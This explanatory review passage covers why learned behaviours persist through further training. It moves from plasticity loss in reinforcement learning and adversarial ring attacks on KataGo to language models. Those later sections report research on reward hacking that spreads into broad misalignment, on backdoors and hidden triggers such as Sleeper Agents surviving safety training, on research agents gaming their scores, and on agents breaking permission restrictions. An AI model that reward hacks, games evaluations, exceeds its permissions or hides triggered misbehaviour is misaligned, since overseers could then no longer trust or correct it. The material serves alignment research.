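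Removing dormant units during training didn't reduce the agent's score, because those units weren't contributing to the current task. The lost capacity matters only when the network needs to learn something else. To test this, the researchers trained a network with many dormant units to copy a better agent. The network's performance got worse as training went on, while a fresh network trained on the same task kept improving.

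Their remedy, ReDo, regularly gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. OpenAI's designers initialised new units the same way so that adding them wouldn't change the agent's behaviour. On 17 Atari games, DQN's performance collapsed when it updated its network more often, but improved when ReDo was used. Networks two or four times as wide had about the same percentage of dormant units and scored only slightly higher, so adding units helped less than making dormant ones useful again. Recycling random units, or the most active ones, made performance collapse.

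### Losing the ability to learn

*Plasticity* is a network's ability to keep learning after earlier training. Losing it is different from forgetting, because a network may still perform an old task well and be unable to learn a new one.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, show that the problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. They trained networks on one task after another, using the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs as well as reinforcement-learning problems. With standard methods, deep networks gradually got worse at learning until they did no better than a shallow network. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), describes a sequence of thousands of ImageNet tasks. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the decline took a few million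 training updates.

Their remedy is *continual backpropagation*, which trains the network as usual but keeps replacing a few of the units that contribute least, so it never resets a whole layer at once. The 2023 paper reports that this robustly solved the problem in its supervised experiments, but its test on reinforcement learning was preliminary.

The main alternative to replacing parts of the network is *regularisation*, which restricts or disturbs the weights during training. One common form, weight decay, penalises large weights, but the evidence for it is mixed. Nikishin and colleagues found that penalising large weights didn't overcome the primacy bias in cases where resets did. In Sokar and colleagues' Atari experiments, weight decay did about as well as resets, and ReDo did better than both.

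More recent research hasn't settled which remedy is best, partly because the cause is still in dispute. According to the economics survey, Clare Lyle and colleagues identified three mechanisms in 2023: units stuck at zero, growing weights, and internal features that become too similar. These don't always occur together, so a method that revives dormant units may not fix the other two problems. *AltNet* (2025) says the precise cause is unknown, which also makes it hard to measure directly whether a network has kept its plasticity.

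*AltNet* also criticises full resets for causing sharp drops in performance. Even a few thousand bad steps may be too many for an agent that controls a real machine. One earlier method reduces the disruption by keeping several networks and resetting one at a time. Other researchers want to change which parts of a network are replaced or how its units respond, as in *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) and *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025).

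After a reset, the new layers learn from the old replay buffer, which contains rewards from the old reward function. If designers have changed the reward function to get different behaviour, they need to recalculate the stored rewards, or the agent may relearn the behaviour they were trying to remove.

### Go positions that self-play rarely produced

An agent can also keep a weakness if training rarely exposes it. OpenAI tested for such weaknesses by letting the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

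Experiments in Go suggest that a high win rate in ordinary play is weak evidence that a program has no hidden weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing itself and is far stronger than any human. Yet Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that an opponent trained to exploit KataGo won 97% of games against it. Amateurs could beat this opponent, but it beat KataGo by creating large ring-shaped groups of stones, whose safety KataGo misjudged. Several other leading Go programs had the same weakness.

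In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs and trained new attackers against each repaired program. The results depend on how much the program searches before each move, measured in *visits*. More search usually helps the program, and the researchers estimated that its play becomes superhuman at about 64 visits.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
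|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | New kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
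| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer started some of its practice games from hand-written examples of the ring attack. These made up 0.08% of games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The program learned to defend well against the original attacker, but lost to variations on it. It also lost to an attack without rings that exploited a rule against repeating positions, even though the network's input already marked the moves that this rule forbids.

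The researchers then spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games. But an attacker trained separately, with less than 5% of KataGo's training computation, beat the final version in 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move. That attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so the defensive training did help, but the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

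KataGo's network mainly detects local patterns, which might have explained why it misjudged large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The new program reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

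A person who understands one ring attack can easily defend against the others, but the repaired programs seemed to learn defenses only against particular versions. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent that chooses moves in the same way gives the program little incentive to explore such positions. They suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks. But in the nine-round repair, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

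### Telling the causes apart

An agent may be hard to change after training because its interface has changed, because its network no longer learns as well, or because its training leaves out the relevant situations. Different tests can distinguish these causes.

| Cause | Test | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | Performance drops as soon as the designers make the change, before further training | Surgery, or introducing the change gradually |
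| Network learns less | A fresh network succeeds with the same data | Resetting layers or recycling units |
| Missing situations | A fresh network trained in the same way has the same weakness | New starting positions or opponents |

The four-legged robot's failure fits a network that has lost some of its ability to learn, because a fresh network succeeded with the same data. In Go, the problem seems to be that training lacked certain positions. The vision transformer was trained from scratch and still had the weakness, and KataGo quickly learned to beat each particular attacker, so it hadn't lost its ability to learn. Resetting KataGo's network would have discarded skill without adding any unfamiliar positions to its training.

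OpenAI Five is harder to classify. In self-play, an agent's habits determine the games it learns from, so an old strategy can limit the data even if the network can still learn. A fairer comparison with Rerun would have been to train two versions of OpenAI Five on the final set-up for another two months, one unchanged and one with some layers reset. If only the reset version had caught up with Rerun, the old network would have been the likely cause of the gap.

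## Language models: training away a behaviour that reward produced

KataGo learned to beat each attacker it trained against, but not the next one. Developers of language models have a similar problem when they use more training to remove an unwanted behaviour that reinforcement learning produced.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Their models learned to reward hack in a realistic version of the company's own training, and then began to misbehave more broadly. The researchers tried to repair them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this reduced misbehaviour in chat tests to zero, but up to 70% of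 the misbehaviour remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. The tests included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

### From one bad habit to others

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when bad behaviour learned in narrow training spreads to unrelated situations. In the original example, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Dubiński and colleagues report that about 20% of its answers to a set of general questions were misaligned, and 65% when the prompts resembled a coding task.

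Reward hacking doesn't always lead to such broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. The model scored 0% on the paper's main measure of misalignment, although an internal feature that the paper links to a "toxic persona" became more active. This model learned to hack from examples, whereas Anthropic's models learned through reinforcement learning. The models and tests also differed, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

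### Why the repair stopped at chat

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy $\pi$ using the situations that come up during training. In its basic form, the update follows

$$\sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $d(s)$ is how often training visits situation $s$, and $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$ there. If training never visits a situation, $d(s)$ is zero and the situation contributes nothing. A bad action that the model almost never takes contributes almost nothing either, just as a mathematics question gives no signal if every sampled answer is wrong.

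Behaviour in other situations can still change, because the same network handles all of them. But training has no way of checking whether it has changed enough. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave is the sum of two numbers, one that applies everywhere and one that applies only to the current kind of task. A sum of $x$ gives a probability of $e^x/(1+e^x)$. Safety training on chat lowers the sum for chat from 2 to −4, and divides the change equally between the two numbers:

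| | Everywhere | Chat only | Agentic tasks only | Misbehaviour in chat | Misbehaviour in agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 0 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| After | −1 | −3 | 0 | 2% | 27% |

Chat training reduces the behaviour on agentic tasks but doesn't eliminate it. More chat training won't help much, because only 2% of the chats still contain anything to correct. Safety training on agentic tasks would provide the training signal that most chats no longer provide.

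The numbers are invented, but Dubiński and colleagues explain their results with a similar split. They suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples changes a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular cues, such as a code template. Later training can undo the general change and leave some of the cue-specific tendencies.

### Clean tests and hidden cues

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. Afterwards the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) requiring answers formatted as a Python string, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

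The remaining 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three trained models). The repair had removed nearly all of the problem even with the cue present. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning throughout, so it supports the explanation of Anthropic's result only indirectly.

Mixing good and bad examples in one training set left far more misalignment. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chats, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned with the coding prompt. In another training set, a fifth of the examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing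 trip instead.

A tester who doesn't know what the bad examples were would have little reason to ask about fishing. Developers can broaden their tests, but Dubiński and colleagues doubt that broader tests reliably catch cues nobody has thought of.

In an earlier experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave maliciously when a particular trigger appeared. This hidden behaviour, called a *backdoor*, survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and *adversarial training*, which searches for inputs that produce the bad behaviour and trains the model not to produce it on them. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

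Later evidence is mixed, but it doesn't suggest that backdoors are easy to remove. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* cites a 2024 finding that harmful tool use planted in agents can survive further fine-tuning on trustworthy data. It also cites an older method that weakens or removes some backdoors by combining fine-tuning with pruning, which deletes parts of the network. Dubiński and colleagues describe a possible obstacle to removal that Lasnier and colleagues found in 2026. In models with a trigger that switches the output language, the trigger used many of the components that normally track that language, so there was no separate module to cut out.

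These backdoors are harder to train away than the behaviour of Anthropic's reward hackers. A secret trigger can be almost any string of text, so safety training is unlikely to include it by chance. But a developer can deliberately include agentic tasks, because they are a known and common use of the model.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

*Inoculation prompting* tries to prevent an unwanted behaviour from spreading. During training, developers use the prompt to request the behaviour or to say that it is acceptable, for example by telling the model that reward hacking is allowed in this task. They leave this instruction out when they use the model.

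In a second paper on the method, *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025), researchers used a training signal that favoured answers that were both playful and brief, but they wanted only playfulness. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model kept almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity once the researchers removed the request. One plausible reason is that the prompt had already made the answers brief, so training put little pressure on the model to become briefer in general. The method overshot with some other combinations of traits.

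According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and the company has begun to use it in training Claude. But the tests behind that figure didn't include the inoculation prompt, and prompts similar to it can bring the behaviour back. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) reports that models inoculated against the effects of insecure code rarely misbehaved by default. However, a prompt such as "You are evil" could make them misbehave relatively easily, and "You write insecure code" also worked to some degree.

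The method seems to work better when a model trains on its own outputs, as it does in *on-policy* reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then asked it unrelated questions under the same prompt. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data cut the rate of misaligned answers from 6.3% to 3.1%.

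Anthropic's main experiments had both advantages. When the researchers instead rewrote finished episodes to include the inoculation prompt and trained a model to copy them, the model still became misaligned, especially on agentic tests.

### How much of the network changes

If reinforcement learning changes a model only slightly, later training to remove a behaviour may leave much of it in place. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a model's weights, across seven algorithms and ten models.

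In a more careful count, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Path Not Taken* that between 36% and 92% of the weights in the models they examined were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. But many of these weights stayed the same because of rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with few digits of precision. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.008 apart, so a weight of 1 that should rise by 0.003 stays at 1. When Zhu and colleagues increased the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights changed.

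The starting model influences where later training changes the weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. The visible changes overlapped more than chance would predict and tended to avoid the weights that contribute most to a layer's main directions. When the researchers scrambled the internal structure of some layers without changing what those layers computed, the overlap there fell to chance level.

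Zhu and colleagues also derive a limit on each training step. If a step changes the policy's output probabilities by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the weights move by at most roughly

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where $\mu$ measures how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO keep $K$ small even without a KL penalty, because they limit how much each update can change an action's probability. But this is a limit on one small step, and thousands of steps in the same direction could still take the model a long way.

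Weight changes during training might also help developers notice reward hacking. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the main directions of the weight updates turned sharply in runs with reward hacking but stayed consistent in runs without it.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

The number of changed weights is a poor predictor of which behaviour survives. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robot task. Both methods could learn the new tasks, but reinforcement learning damaged older abilities much less, even without a KL penalty.

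They explain the difference with a task that has several correct answers. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity (even or odd). Suppose that, when shown a 4, the untrained network answers 4 with probability 0.6, 2 and 8 with probability 0.1 each, and odd digits with probability 0.2 in total. Reinforcement learning rewards every even answer equally, so it can remove the odd answers and keep the proportions of the rest. The probabilities of 4, 2 and 8 become 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and the KL divergence from the old policy is $\log(1/0.8) = 0.22$. Supervised examples that always answer 2 are also correct, but copying them exactly gives a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.1) = 2.30$.

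Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the successful policy closest to the starting one. In the digit task, the KL divergence between the old and new policies, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. Supervised training on answers chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from staying close to the old policy.

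Other experiments qualify this. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning generally forgets less, but shows that supervised fine-tuning can forget less when the starting policy concentrates on a single kind of answer. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found no consistent benefit in distillation from training on the model's own outputs, and the learning rate mattered more. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found that two methods shifted a model's outputs by almost the same amount, but the model retained 95% of its earlier performance with one and 83% with the other. The size of the shift is therefore not always a good guide to forgetting.

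### The same property can protect a bad habit

Shenfeld and colleagues measured how well useful abilities survive training, but their explanation applies whether or not the old behaviour is useful. If two answers earn the same reward, training that stays as close as possible to the old policy keeps their old proportions, even if one contains something the developers dislike. The optimal policy under a KL penalty also keeps these proportions. If the reference model already reward hacks, the penalty also discourages changes that would remove the hack.

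A result in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this more precise. Let $\eta_{\text{old}}$ and $\eta_{\text{new}}$ be a model's average reward on an earlier task before and after further training. Then

$$|\eta_{\text{old}} - \eta_{\text{new}}| \le B \sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\, \bar D}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the length of a response in tokens, and $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence per token on the earlier task. The paper uses this limit to control the loss of skills. But the reward can be any bounded score, so we can count each misbehaving response as 1 and every other response as 0. The formula then limits how much a repair can reduce misbehaviour.

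Suppose a model misbehaves in 70% of agentic tasks with 200-token responses, and chat training changes its behaviour on these tasks by an average of 0.0001 per token. The misbehaviour rate can then change by at most $\sqrt{100 \times 0.0001} = 0.1$, so the model still misbehaves in at least 60% of them. With 20,000-token responses, the limit rises to 1 and no longer rules out any misbehaviour rate. A small average change per token doesn't guarantee that the misbehaviour survives, because small changes can add up over a long task.

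### Drifting back towards pretraining

Corrections to a model's behaviour may also be temporary. In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict far more text than developers later use to correct it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models therefore tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, a property it calls *elasticity*.

They compare the model to two springs joined end to end. A pull stretches the stiffer spring less, and in their theory a larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the safety data, a small amount of new training disturbs what the model learned from the safety data about 1,000 times as much as what it learned from pretraining.

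One set of experiments tested whether models resist moving away from pretraining. The researchers saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier versions on later answers, and later versions on earlier answers. The second direction gave a lower error in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The smallest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. However, the two directions used different answers, and the earlier answers may simply have been easier to predict.

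The other experiments tested how easily further training reverses fine-tuning. They trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The initial drop was also faster in larger models (sizes ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining.

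The second stage taught the opposite behaviour directly, so the drop alone doesn't prove that pretraining pulled the models back. The theory also treats the data as if the model learned it all at once, although real training happens in stages. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about how the data is distributed needs more evidence, and that they didn't test elasticity throughout pretraining and later training because of the cost.

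Elasticity doesn't imply that every bad behaviour will last. Further training might undo a behaviour learned through reinforcement learning as easily as it undoes safety training, since both come after pretraining. But according to Dubiński and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers suggest that pretraining leads models to associate reward hacking with other misbehaviour. If so, removing the reward hacking may be easier than removing the association.

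### Repairs that worked in new situations

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that developers can repair unwanted behaviour. The study used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that reduce ten failures in small language models, including deception, reward hacking and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

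For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five tests at once. The researchers calculated how far each method closed the gap between the original score and a perfect score on each test, then took the geometric mean across the tests. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%, so agents couldn't do well by neglecting one test. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities.

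For all ten failures, the leading method also improved scores on a test that the agents had never seen. The researchers then used Petri, an automated audit in which another model tries to provoke bad behaviour over one, three or five turns. The repaired models did better than the originals for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The audit is a more independent check than the unseen test, because the researchers used the unseen test to choose which methods to try in the audit and on the larger models, but didn't use the audit to choose anything.

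When agents worked on only one test during the repair, their improvements didn't generalise. Some agents also tried to cheat, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. The researchers detected and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs.

These repairs passed much broader tests than a repeat of the training questions. But Chen and colleagues started with publicly released models instead of training a bad habit into models themselves, so they had no known training situation to recreate in a test. Repairs can therefore carry over to new situations, but a cue like the coding prompt might still bring the old behaviour back.

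*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested such a difference in context by changing an agent's permissions while keeping the task and score the same. An agent trained only to complete tasks did so without breaking the restrictions in 25.0% of attempts, compared with 72.9% for the original model. Training that also penalised violations raised the figure to 91.7%. This agent also did more useful work than the original, so it hadn't just learned to refuse. Because its training started from the original model, the result shows that a better reward can prevent the habit of breaking the rules, but not that it can remove the habit once learned.

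A repaired model may also be trained further before anyone uses it. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) therefore proposes testing repairs after two kinds of further fine-tuning, one on harmless data and one meant to bring back the old behaviour.
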